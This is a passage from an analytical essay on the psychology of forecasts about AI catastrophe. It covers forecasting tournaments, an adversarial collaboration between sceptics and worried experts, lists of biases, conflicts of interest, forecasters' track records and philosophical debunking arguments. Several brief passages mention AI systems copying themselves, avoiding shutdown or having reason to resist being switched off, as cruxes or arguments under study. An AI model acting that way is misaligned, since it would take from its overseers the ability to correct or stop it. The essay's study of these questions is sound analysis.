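If disagreement came mainly from not knowing the other side's arguments, explaining those arguments should reduce it. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this from June to October 2022 in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, with 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions about events up to about two years ahead. Participants wrote out their reasoning, discussed it in teams and revised their forecasts. The institute paid for persuasive explanations as well as accuracy. Since nobody can check a forecast for 2100 now, it rewarded participants on questions that far ahead for correctly predicting what other participants would say.

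The table gives the median forecasts that Rose Hadshar and the institute reported for AI. Of the experts, it includes only the 30 or so who specialised in AI.

| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes a catastrophe that kills over 10% of people within five years | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI reduces the population below 5,000 | 0.38% | 3% |

Few participants in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) changed their minds. The paper says that this would be puzzling if they had been carefully weighing evidence, but less so if they were looking for confirmation of what they already thought. The participants most worried about AI also overestimated how worried others were about the long term. That fits the confirmation explanation, but could also come from spending time with like-minded people. About 42% of the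 experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which has long taken AI risk seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

Some participants blamed the format. One recalled that feedback often took more than a week, and by then he had forgotten his own reasoning. Another doubted that comment threads could change anyone's mind on such complicated subjects. About half of the experts dropped out, so those who stayed may have been unusually committed to their views.

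Different expectations about when powerful AI will arrive explain only a small part of the gap between the superforecasters and the experts. A follow-up survey asked participants to suppose that AGI arrives by 2070. The superforecasters' median estimate of the probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' estimate had been about nine times as high as the superforecasters', and it was still six times as high when both groups made this assumption.

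An explanation based on fear of death fits poorly with the forecasts for other dangers. A superforecaster who played down AI to avoid thinking about dying should have played down nuclear war too. But the superforecasters put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 at 4%, almost twice their figure for AI. The two groups also disagreed least about nuclear war and most about AI, so something specific to AI must account for much of the gap.

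People who gave high estimates of the risk from AI usually also gave high estimates for pandemics and nuclear war. This pattern could come from anxiety, a greater willingness to trust long theoretical arguments, or a habit of never writing down very small numbers.

### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

In April and May 2023 the institute brought together a smaller group that disagreed even more, for what it calls an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The 11 worried participants were all domain experts, referred by the effective altruism community and by staff of Open Philanthropy, the charitable funder that paid for the project. Over eight weeks the typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the typical worried participant spent 31.

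The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the sceptics' median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because AI had started to get attention from politicians and the public after the release of GPT-4, a reason unrelated to the sceptics' arguments.

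Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was not the main problem. Both groups also thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. They disagreed about what would follow:

- how long it will take AI to far exceed people in every relevant domain
- how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to human extinction
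- whether killing every last person would remain difficult even for a very advanced AI
- how well society will respond to the danger.

These beliefs rested on more general assumptions. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the worried experts from the extinction of many other large mammals after humans arrived on most continents. The worried experts were also more willing to rely on arguments with several theoretical steps, while the sceptics wanted to see dangerous behaviour demonstrated.

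Participants then looked for cruxes, questions whose answers by 2030 would change people's forecasts. The institute gives the example of someone who starts at 25% and thinks a certain event has a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, this person's estimate falls to 6.2%, and otherwise it rises to 29.7%. The two possibilities have to average out to the starting figure:

0.20 × 6.2% + 0.80 × 29.7% ≈ 25%

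At least half of each group had a question roughly this informative, but the questions mostly differed between the groups. The best shared crux was whether independent evaluators would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

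The groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The sceptics gave a 30% chance and the worried experts a 40% chance that AI would cause extinction, a huge fall in population or widespread misery in that time. The median worried expert expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450.

The sceptics assumed that change is generally slow, which gave them a reason for their date that didn't depend on AI. A terror management theorist might still find the date suspicious, since putting a danger off until after one's own death is a standard proximal defence. But the sceptics also spent far longer thinking about the subject than their opponents, and several called their own estimates worryingly high, which people don't usually do when they are trying to keep a thought out of mind.

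The institute leaves open whether motivated reasoning or personality contributed to the disagreement. Its staff noticed that sceptics met deadlines more often and answered more emails, which may mean they were more conscientious, and early readers of the report guessed that the worried group was more open to new experiences, but the participants took no personality test. For both groups, one of the most informative cruxes was whether their own peers would change their minds. The institute thinks this is mainly because people would assume that peers they trust had learned something new, but it could also reflect pressure to agree.

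### Forecasts in 2026

These projects predate most of the recent progress in AI. In 2025 the institute began surveying a standing panel every month. The panel, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), includes computer scientists, economists, superforecasters and members of the public.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, which covers April and May 2026, found that the experts and superforecasters on its panel expect AGI at about the same time. Both groups' median forecast was an 80% chance that most panellists will agree AGI exists before 2100. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Both groups also expected AI to have a larger effect on society by 2040 than they had the previous summer. On a ten-point scale, superforecasters' forecasts rose by 0.39 and experts'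 by 0.20. As a group, superforecasters seem to respond more to progress they can observe than to arguments, as the sceptics in 2023 said they would.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, based on a survey in May and June 2026, reports that the median expert gives a 2% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 if AI progresses slowly and remains an assistant to human workers. The median estimate is 10% if AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030. A catastrophe here means that more than 10% of people die within five years, so these are not estimates of extinction.

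One assumption about the speed of progress therefore multiplies the typical expert's estimate by five. Two experts who agree about everything else could give estimates of 2% and 10% without either being frightened or in denial. This doesn't contradict the 2022 results, in which timelines explained little of the gap, because an assumption can raise everyone's estimate and still leave two groups far apart.

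In their written explanations, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress leaves less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before a larger one killed a tenth of humanity.

### Biases that researchers have named

Researchers have suggested plenty of biases that might affect their colleagues. In 2018 Andrew Critch, who works on AI safety, drafted a list of biases likely to impair judgements of AI risk. Many findings in psychology had already failed to replicate, so he chose effects that he thought had held up:

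- **Illusion of control.** People overestimate how far an outcome depends on them, so developers may think they can control a system that they can't.
- **Scope insensitivity.** People's concern hardly grows with the size of a problem. A danger to billions may feel little worse than a danger to thousands.
- **Escalation of commitment.** People put more into a failing plan because they have already put so much in. Software teams seem especially prone to this.
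- **Mere exposure.** People come to like what they see often, and developers see their own system every day.
- **Optimism bias.** People think that bad things are less likely to happen to them than to others.

Critch's list did not include terror management, although he could have cited hundreds of published experiments. But the evidence he did cite has some of the same weaknesses as the terror management research. He relied on a 1989 meta-analysis of 208 experiments for mere exposure and a 1996 meta-analysis of 53 experiments for illusion of control. Burke's meta-analysis of reminders of death also looked solid until researchers corrected it for unpublished failures.

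Critch concentrated on reasons for underestimating the danger, because he thought overestimation was not holding AI back. Some of the biases he lists could also lead people to overestimate it. A person who has given up a career to prevent an AI catastrophe has also committed heavily to a plan, and may find it hard to conclude that the danger was small. Most of the list is also about developers misjudging a system they have built, which is different from judging a general argument about AI.

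*AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) sorts sceptics' objections into six groups, from "too far away" and "we can always just turn it off" to the view that smarter beings should be allowed to win. Yampolskiy thinks many critics raise these objections because they have not read the literature or have met only weak versions of the argument. Others, he says, assume that expertise in building AI makes them experts in its safety, which he compares to expecting a cement specialist to know where a building's emergency exits should go. He also points to optimism bias and confirmation bias, the habit of interpreting information to support what one already believes.

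The psychological reason closest to terror management theory comes from Seth Baum, whom Yampolskiy quotes. Baum suggests that superintelligence threatens people's sense of their own worth, since it is hard to feel capable when a machine will soon outdo you, and that some people will reject the idea for this reason even if it is true. Self-esteem also matters in terror management theory, but as protection against the fear of death, whereas Baum's explanation doesn't depend on that fear. An experiment could separate the two explanations by comparing how people respond to a forecast of harmless AI that surpasses everyone, which threatens only their self-worth, and a forecast of a deadly pandemic, which threatens only their lives.

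Yampolskiy is hardly neutral, since he puts the probability of catastrophe at 99%, and confirmation bias can also affect someone that certain. He compares denying AI risk to denying climate change, which assumes that the danger is well established, and sceptics dispute that. His explanations may be right about some sceptics, but he offers no data on how many.

### Money and careers

Yampolskiy puts particular weight on conflicts of interest. Someone whose salary, reputation and stock options depend on AI will find it hard to accept that AI may be unsafe and need outside control, and he points to how tobacco and oil companies behaved. He also reports that some senior researchers got in touch about a paper on deliberately malicious AI because they worried it would affect research funding.

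People who warn about AI have interests too. A safety researcher's job and grants depend on others believing that there is a danger to study, and someone known for predicting catastrophe would lose standing by taking the prediction back. Some of the main studies of expert opinion also have ties to this side. O'Donovan and colleagues criticise AI Impacts for its focus on existential risk. The fellowship that funded Field's survey also supplied most of the safety researchers who took part in it. Open Philanthropy paid for the adversarial collaboration and helped find its worried participants. All this affects who gets asked and which questions are used, but it doesn't show that anyone's answers were biased.

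There is little evidence on how much incentives matter. In Field's survey, industry staff were slightly more likely than academics to think catastrophic risks overstated (3.57 against 3.27), as one would expect if financial motives influenced their views. But they were less likely to agree that safety work slows progress and wastes time (1.86 against 2.29), and there were too few of them for either difference to mean much. People also choose jobs that suit their beliefs, so even a clear difference would not show that incentives caused it. A better study would ask the same researchers to estimate the risks before and after they join or leave an AI company.

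Incentives within a company can also conflict. A warning that a product could end the world may lead to regulation, but it also implies that the product is extremely powerful, which investors may like.

### Which way forecasts have been wrong

Checking forecasts against events can reveal errors without any theory about the forecasters' motives. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) checked about 18 months of predictions. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts somewhat less, and company leaders were a little too optimistic. Superforecasters thought OpenAI and Anthropic would reach a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies had reached $100 billion by July. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open mathematics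 problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026.

Forecasters made the same error on the tournament's own questions. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%.

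*AI 2027* made the opposite mistake. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate they later revised to about 75%. So some of the people most associated with alarm about AI expected faster progress than occurred, though their predictions were closer than most.

Forecasters had more ordinary reasons than denial for underestimating AI progress. Todd, whose own forecasts were also mostly too low, says he couldn't tell whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also failed to see that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. The tournament's forecasters also expected cheap green hydrogen and carbon capture to arrive sooner than they did. Underestimating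 AI and overestimating climate technology could both make the future look safer than it was, as optimism bias would predict. But the experts were more wrong than the superforecasters about climate technology and less wrong about AI, so a general wish for reassurance doesn't explain the pattern well.

The forecasts that Todd scored are about capabilities, revenue and use at work, not catastrophe. Someone who was wrong about how quickly AI would learn mathematics may still be right that people will keep it under control. The institute found almost no correlation between participants' short-term accuracy, based on the 38 of 172 tournament questions that had been settled, and how likely they thought an existential catastrophe was. The next large group of questions will be settled in 2030.

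## If a bias were shown, would it count against the arguments?

Suppose psychologists ran the missing experiments and found that thinking about death makes people expect an AI catastrophe. Many people would take that as a reason to dismiss the forecasts. Philosophers call this a debunking argument, which challenges a belief by pointing to its cause. As Korman notes in *Debunking arguments*, they have used such arguments against beliefs about subjects as different as religion, mathematics and colour.

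Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, sets out the general form, which has two premises. Applied to AI, it goes like this:

1. People believe that AI is likely to cause a catastrophe because they fear death.
2. Fear of death is "off track", Kahane's term for a process that does not track the truth.
3. Therefore, their belief is unjustified.

Even if both premises are true, it doesn't follow that AI is safe. If an inspector tosses a coin to decide whether a bridge will hold, the inspector's belief is unjustified, but the toss doesn't affect the bridge's strength.

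### Causes and reasons

Rejecting a claim just because of where it came from is called the genetic fallacy. Kahane gives the example of a theory that Karl Marx's ideas about alienation came from self-loathing caused by a painful skin disease. Even if the theory is right, anyone who wants to refute Marx still has to find something wrong with the reasons he gave.

C. S. Lewis made the same complaint in a 1941 essay. He imagined believing, after doing his accounts, that he had a lot of money in the bank. To find out whether this was wishful thinking, someone would have to check the sums, not study his psychology. It would be worth asking why he had made a mistake only if the sums were wrong. Lewis called the habit of skipping the first step "Bulverism", after an invented character who discovered as a small boy that he could win arguments by explaining why his opponents were wrong without first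 showing that they were.

Lewis's advice works when the sums are available. If he had asked for a loan but refused to show his accounts, the bank would have had good reason to ask whether he tended to exaggerate. Similarly, readers who take an expert's word about AI risk should care what else might have produced the expert's opinion, though they have less need to if they can follow the argument themselves.

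Some causes of a belief are also good reasons for it. White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, gives the example of believing that a friend's new baby is a boy because he remembers that the baby's name is Owen. The memory causes the belief and supports it. "You only believe in AI risk because you read that essay" is therefore not an objection unless someone also says what was wrong with the essay. Explaining a belief in terms of brain chemistry doesn't discredit it either. *When and Why People Deem Explanations "Debunking"* quotes a newspaper headline describing a woman's belief in God as really a chemical reaction. The same description applies to everyone's belief that Paris is in France, and it gives no reason to doubt that belief.

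### How much of the belief would fear explain?

For the first premise to hold, Kahane requires the off-track cause to explain the belief so completely that good reasons play no part. Einstein might never have taken up physics if he had been a better musician, but that is no reason to doubt relativity. Similarly, a programmer might start reading about AI out of fear of death, then spend a year checking the arguments and find them sound. In that case, the arguments might explain the belief. The premise could still hold if fear also biased the checking, for example by making the programmer accept weak arguments for danger and look harder for flaws in arguments against it.

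The effects that psychologists have measured are far too small to meet this standard. As an illustration, suppose that people's estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. If reminders of death have an effect of d = 0.37, which corresponds to the r = .18 that Chen and colleagues recommended, they move the average by

0.37 × 25 ≈ 9 points

If a group's average estimate would otherwise have been 20%, a reminder of death would raise it to 29% with r = .18, or to 22.5% with d = 0.1. Someone who knew about the bias could reasonably subtract the difference from a frightened group's average, but the original 20% would remain. Even with r = .18, the reminder accounts for only about 3% of the variation in people's answers (0.18² ≈ 0.03).

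This correction applies to averages. Subtracting nine points from one person's estimate of 5% would make no sense. The experiments compare people who have just written about death with people who have not, so they can't measure the constant fear of death that both groups share. This fear might have a much larger effect, as a terror management theorist could argue, but the first premise would then rest on something nobody has measured.

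### Fear that fits the danger

The second premise is true of some fears and false of others. Everyone will die whatever happens with AI, so a reminder of death gives a reader no information about AI. But people can also become afraid because they have learned something. A hotel guest who sees smoke under the door is frightened, and that fear doesn't make the guest's belief in a fire suspect.

Fear is a poor guide to the danger if it would have been just as strong with weaker evidence. This is true of someone who finds a film about killer robots as frightening as the results of a careful safety test. If the test results alarm them but the film doesn't, their fear may be a reasonable guide.

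Fear can also be appropriate when the feared event probably won't happen. A person who puts the chance of everyone dying at 5% expects to survive, but still has good reason to be afraid. Psychologists who found that this person was frightened would learn nothing about whether 5% is too high.

### What a frightened expert's word is worth

Most readers can't check every step of the case for AI catastrophe, so they rely partly on what experts think. Here a bias would matter, and Bayes' rule shows how much. The rule works with odds:

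new odds = old odds × (chance of alarm if the danger is real / chance of alarm if it is not)

The numbers in this example are invented. A reader thinks there is a 10% chance that the danger is real, which is odds of 1 to 9. The reader also expects 60% of experts to be alarmed if the danger is real and 20% if it is not. Alarm is then three times as likely if the danger is real, so hearing from one alarmed expert triples the odds to 3 to 9, or 25%.

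Now suppose that fear of death also alarms three in eight of the experts who would otherwise be calm, whether or not the danger is real. The share of experts who are alarmed rises to 75% if the danger is real and 50% if it is not. The ratio of the two shares falls to 1.5, so the odds become 1.5 to 9 and the reader's belief rises to only about 14%.

The last row of the table reverses the bias, so that denial calms three in eight of the experts who would otherwise be alarmed.

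| | Experts alarmed if danger is real | Experts alarmed if it is not | Belief after hearing an alarmed expert | Belief after hearing a calm expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bias | 60% | 20% | 25% | 5.3% |
| Fear causes alarm | 75% | 50% | 14% | 5.3% |
| Fear causes denial | 37.5% | 12.5% | 25% | 7.4% |

A bias towards alarm makes alarmed experts less informative, but in this example calm experts remain as informative as before. A bias towards denial makes only calm experts less informative. If fear made every expert alarmed regardless of the facts, hearing from one would leave the reader's estimate at 10%, where it started. A reader who had raised their estimate to 25% because of the expert should lower it back to 10%, but no further.

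Showing a bias would not weaken an argument that readers can check for themselves. For example, the argument that a system with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off is equally strong whether the person making it is terrified or calm.

But forecasts about AI also depend on judgements that are harder to check. When sceptics and worried experts worked together in 2023, they disagreed about how fast the world usually changes and how far to trust a long theoretical argument. Kahane, who is mainly interested in moral beliefs, says that debunking matters most when people have run out of reasons and fall back on intuition. An estimate such as 20% usually relies heavily on intuition, so proof of a bias would weaken the number more than the steps that led to it. Fear could also affect which arguments people look for, so a reader may correctly judge ten arguments for danger to be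 sound but never look for the best ones against it.

### AI catastrophe as religious prophecy

*The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims* (Ember, 2022) makes a debunking argument based on culture. Ember posted the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum while an undergraduate in philosophy and religious studies. It compares climate scientists, AI researchers who warn of catastrophe, and evangelical Christians who expect the end of the world, and judges each group by its methods and past predictions.

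Climate scientists do well by this standard, and AI researchers do badly. Ember cites an assessment of 17 climate models published between 1970 and 2000, all of which correctly projected warming. In AI, a 1973 report described widespread disappointment in the field, and Japan spent $850 million on an ambitious project that ended in 1992 with little to show for it. Ember also cites the religion scholar Robert Geraci, who pointed out that some AI enthusiasts expect people to live for ever in perfect virtual bodies, much as early Christians expected God to give them new bodies.

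This is a better argument than saying that worried people are scared, because a record of failed predictions is evidence against the method that produced them. Ember also doesn't claim that AI is harmless, and spends the last part of the essay on the danger of automated systems that pursue profit regardless of the harm.

Still, the failures Ember cites were old, and most were promises that AI would soon be very capable. Such failures count against forecasts that powerful AI is near, but not against the claim that it would be dangerous. When a commenter listed recent cases in which AI had beaten expectations, Ember replied that these made AI risk more credible "to some degree". Forecasters have mostly continued to underestimate AI since then. Another commenter objected that Ember had compared different things, since many intermediate predictions had come true in both climate science and AI,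 while the predicted catastrophe had happened in neither.

Geraci's comparison is mainly about the hope of digital immortality, and the argument for AI catastrophe does not depend on that hope. Someone can think uploading minds is a fantasy and still worry that nobody knows how to control a very capable machine.

Religious culture may have shaped how people talk about AI, but it can't by itself explain why they started worrying about technology when they did. If Christian stories about the end of the world were enough to make people fear technology, such fears should have been common in the late nineteenth century, when trains, electric light and mass production were transforming city life. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) finds no popular anxiety about a technological apocalypse in that period. The closest thing to it was worry about the coal supply.

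The broader objection is that everyone who has predicted the end of the world has been wrong. *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* mentions one reply, which is that modern arguments may be better than the old ones. A commenter on Ember's essay replied that our survival so far might just be luck, since nobody would be here to notice if humanity had died out. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, rejects the idea that this selection effect biases estimates of risk based on the historical record. If Thomas is right, the failed predictions are some evidence against new ones. But they are stronger evidence against predictions made in the same way, so errors in interpreting scripture tell us little about the risk from AI.

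In *Dreaming of the End of the World*, the philosopher Neil Levy accepts that people enjoy stories about the apocalypse, and that this is a reason to be somewhat suspicious of predictions of catastrophe. He suggests judging such predictions by the evidence believers cite and by whether they risk or give up anything important because of their beliefs. In a May 2012 poll, 8% of people around the world said that the world would end that December, yet few seem to have taken out large loans, which they would never have had to repay if they were right. Climate scientists, by contrast, work to high standards of evidence, and some have decided not to have children. Levy thinks it is probably too soon to judge the experts who predict an AI catastrophe.

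Coxon's resignation from Anthropic looks like the kind of costly action Levy has in mind, but such action only shows that someone means what they say. Terror management theory is about sincerely held beliefs, so sincerity can't count against it. Levy's other test, the quality of the evidence, is more useful, and applying it means examining the arguments.

### AI catastrophe as a symptom

*Paranoia, Cognitive Biases, and Catastrophic Thought Patterns*, another forum post, attributes extreme fear of AI to individual psychology instead. It compares the fear to paranoid personality disorder, obsessive-compulsive disorder and bipolar mania, and describes it as a way of projecting other anxieties onto a new technology. It includes no measurements of people who have this fear.

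The post also has a problem of definition. *Paranoia* (Gary, 2025), a Johns Hopkins psychiatry guide, describes paranoid delusions as "fixed, false, and idiosyncratic". A clinician therefore needs grounds for thinking a belief is false before calling it a delusion, and can't use the diagnosis to show that it is false. "Fixed" and "idiosyncratic" don't fit many worried experts, since the worried group in the 2023 project lowered its median estimate and plenty of AI researchers share some of the concern.

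According to the post, many people who expect a catastrophe see AI as a malevolent being waiting to betray humanity. Some may, but the usual argument requires only a capable system with the wrong goals, so showing that AI has no malice would not weaken it.

The post is more moderate than its list of disorders suggests. It accepts that nuclear war is a real danger and that some AI risks deserve serious attention. Its advice, such as limiting worry to a fixed period of 15 to 30 minutes a day, is sensible for anyone who can't stop thinking about the subject. Limiting worry this way could make a person feel better whether or not the danger is real. The advice to avoid forums where people discuss apocalyptic scenarios is riskier, because a reader who followed it might also miss the best arguments.

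One of Ember's commenters answered this kind of explanation with a good example. A hypochondriac is so afraid of lung cancer that he gives up smoking, then dies in a car crash because he wasn't wearing a seatbelt. He worried too much and neglected another danger, but he was still right that smoking causes lung cancer.

### The same argument against sceptics

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Belief* recounts a story about the opposite bias by W. K. Clifford, a Victorian mathematician and philosopher. A shipowner suspects his ship is unsound but knows repairs would be expensive. He pushes his doubts aside until he sincerely believes the ship is safe. He then sells the tickets, and collects the insurance when the ship sinks. Clifford held that the shipowner had no right to his belief on the evidence he had.

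A debunking argument can also be made against the belief that AI is safe: people hold it because they can't bear to think about dying, this cause does not track the truth, and so their belief is unjustified. This argument has the same form as the one against alarm, and terror management theory supports the first premise of each about equally well. Kahane notes that debunking explanations can apply to both sides of a dispute. If both arguments succeed here, the reader should give less weight to what either side believes and go back to the evidence about AI.

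Explanations based on money and ideology can be used just as easily against either side. Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, attributes the bold predictions common in AI partly to researchers' worldviews and partly to opportunism. These could lead researchers to promise a cure for all disease as well as to warn of extinction.

According to terror management theory, everyone's worldview helps to control their fear of death. If that were enough to discredit alarm about AI, it would also discredit faith in democracy and in science, including psychologists' confidence in terror management theory. Kahane makes a similar objection to philosophers who use evolution to debunk only the moral intuitions they reject, since evolution may have shaped all the others too. Anyone who wants to debunk alarm about AI in particular needs evidence that fear has distorted it more than other beliefs.

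An experiment might show that reminders of death raise most people's estimates of AI risk and lower hardly anyone's. That would be a reason to give less weight to the views of alarmed experts than to those of calm ones. The two sides would also deserve different treatment if one had arguments that outsiders could check while the other relied on its reputation.

Whether people avoid evidence they could easily get also matters. Clifford's shipowner could have had the ship inspected. An AI company that chose not to test a model for dangerous behaviour would be in much the same position, and so would a campaigner who refused to read reassuring test results.

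The argument also applies to sceptics, even if they call their view the default. "AI will almost certainly not cause a catastrophe" is a forecast, and fear or wishful thinking could have produced it. Someone who declines to make any estimate has no belief to debunk, but still has to decide which precautions are worth taking.

### Habits that help in either direction

People usually can't tell whether fear is making them overestimate or underestimate a risk. Some habits should limit both errors, although there is little direct evidence that they work for AI risk.

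One way to guard against bias is to say in advance what would change your mind. Ember did this in the comments, saying that AI would become a higher priority than climate change if general AI existed but remained contained, and higher still if it had nearly escaped. This would make it harder for Ember to explain away such an event later. But the exercise is unlikely to produce agreement, since even the best shared crux in the 2023 project would hardly have narrowed the gap.

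Recording forecasts seems to have done more to expose errors than theorizing about forecasters' motives. Because people had put numbers on AI progress, everyone could later see that the tournament forecasts from 2022 were too low and those in *AI 2027* were too high. But a good record of forecasting AI progress may not be much help in judging the risk of extinction, and nobody will be able to score a forecast of extinction if it comes true.

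It may also help to judge an argument before knowing its conclusion. People are more willing to accept a faulty argument when they find its conclusion believable, a tendency called belief bias. A reader could decide whether each step of an argument about an unnamed system follows, and only then learn that the system is an AI and the conclusion is human extinction.

The history of terror management theory offers some indirect support. Journals seem to have favoured positive results for decades, but the journal that accepted the Barcelona replication without seeing its results published a null finding. This is only one article, and fear of death presumably wasn't why editors preferred positive findings.

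No one appears to have tried hiding the conclusion of an argument about AI risk, though the experiment would be cheap. Researchers could give everyone the same argument with the same mistake in it, tell some readers that it proves AI will kill everyone and others that it proves AI is safe, and count how many in each group find the mistake.
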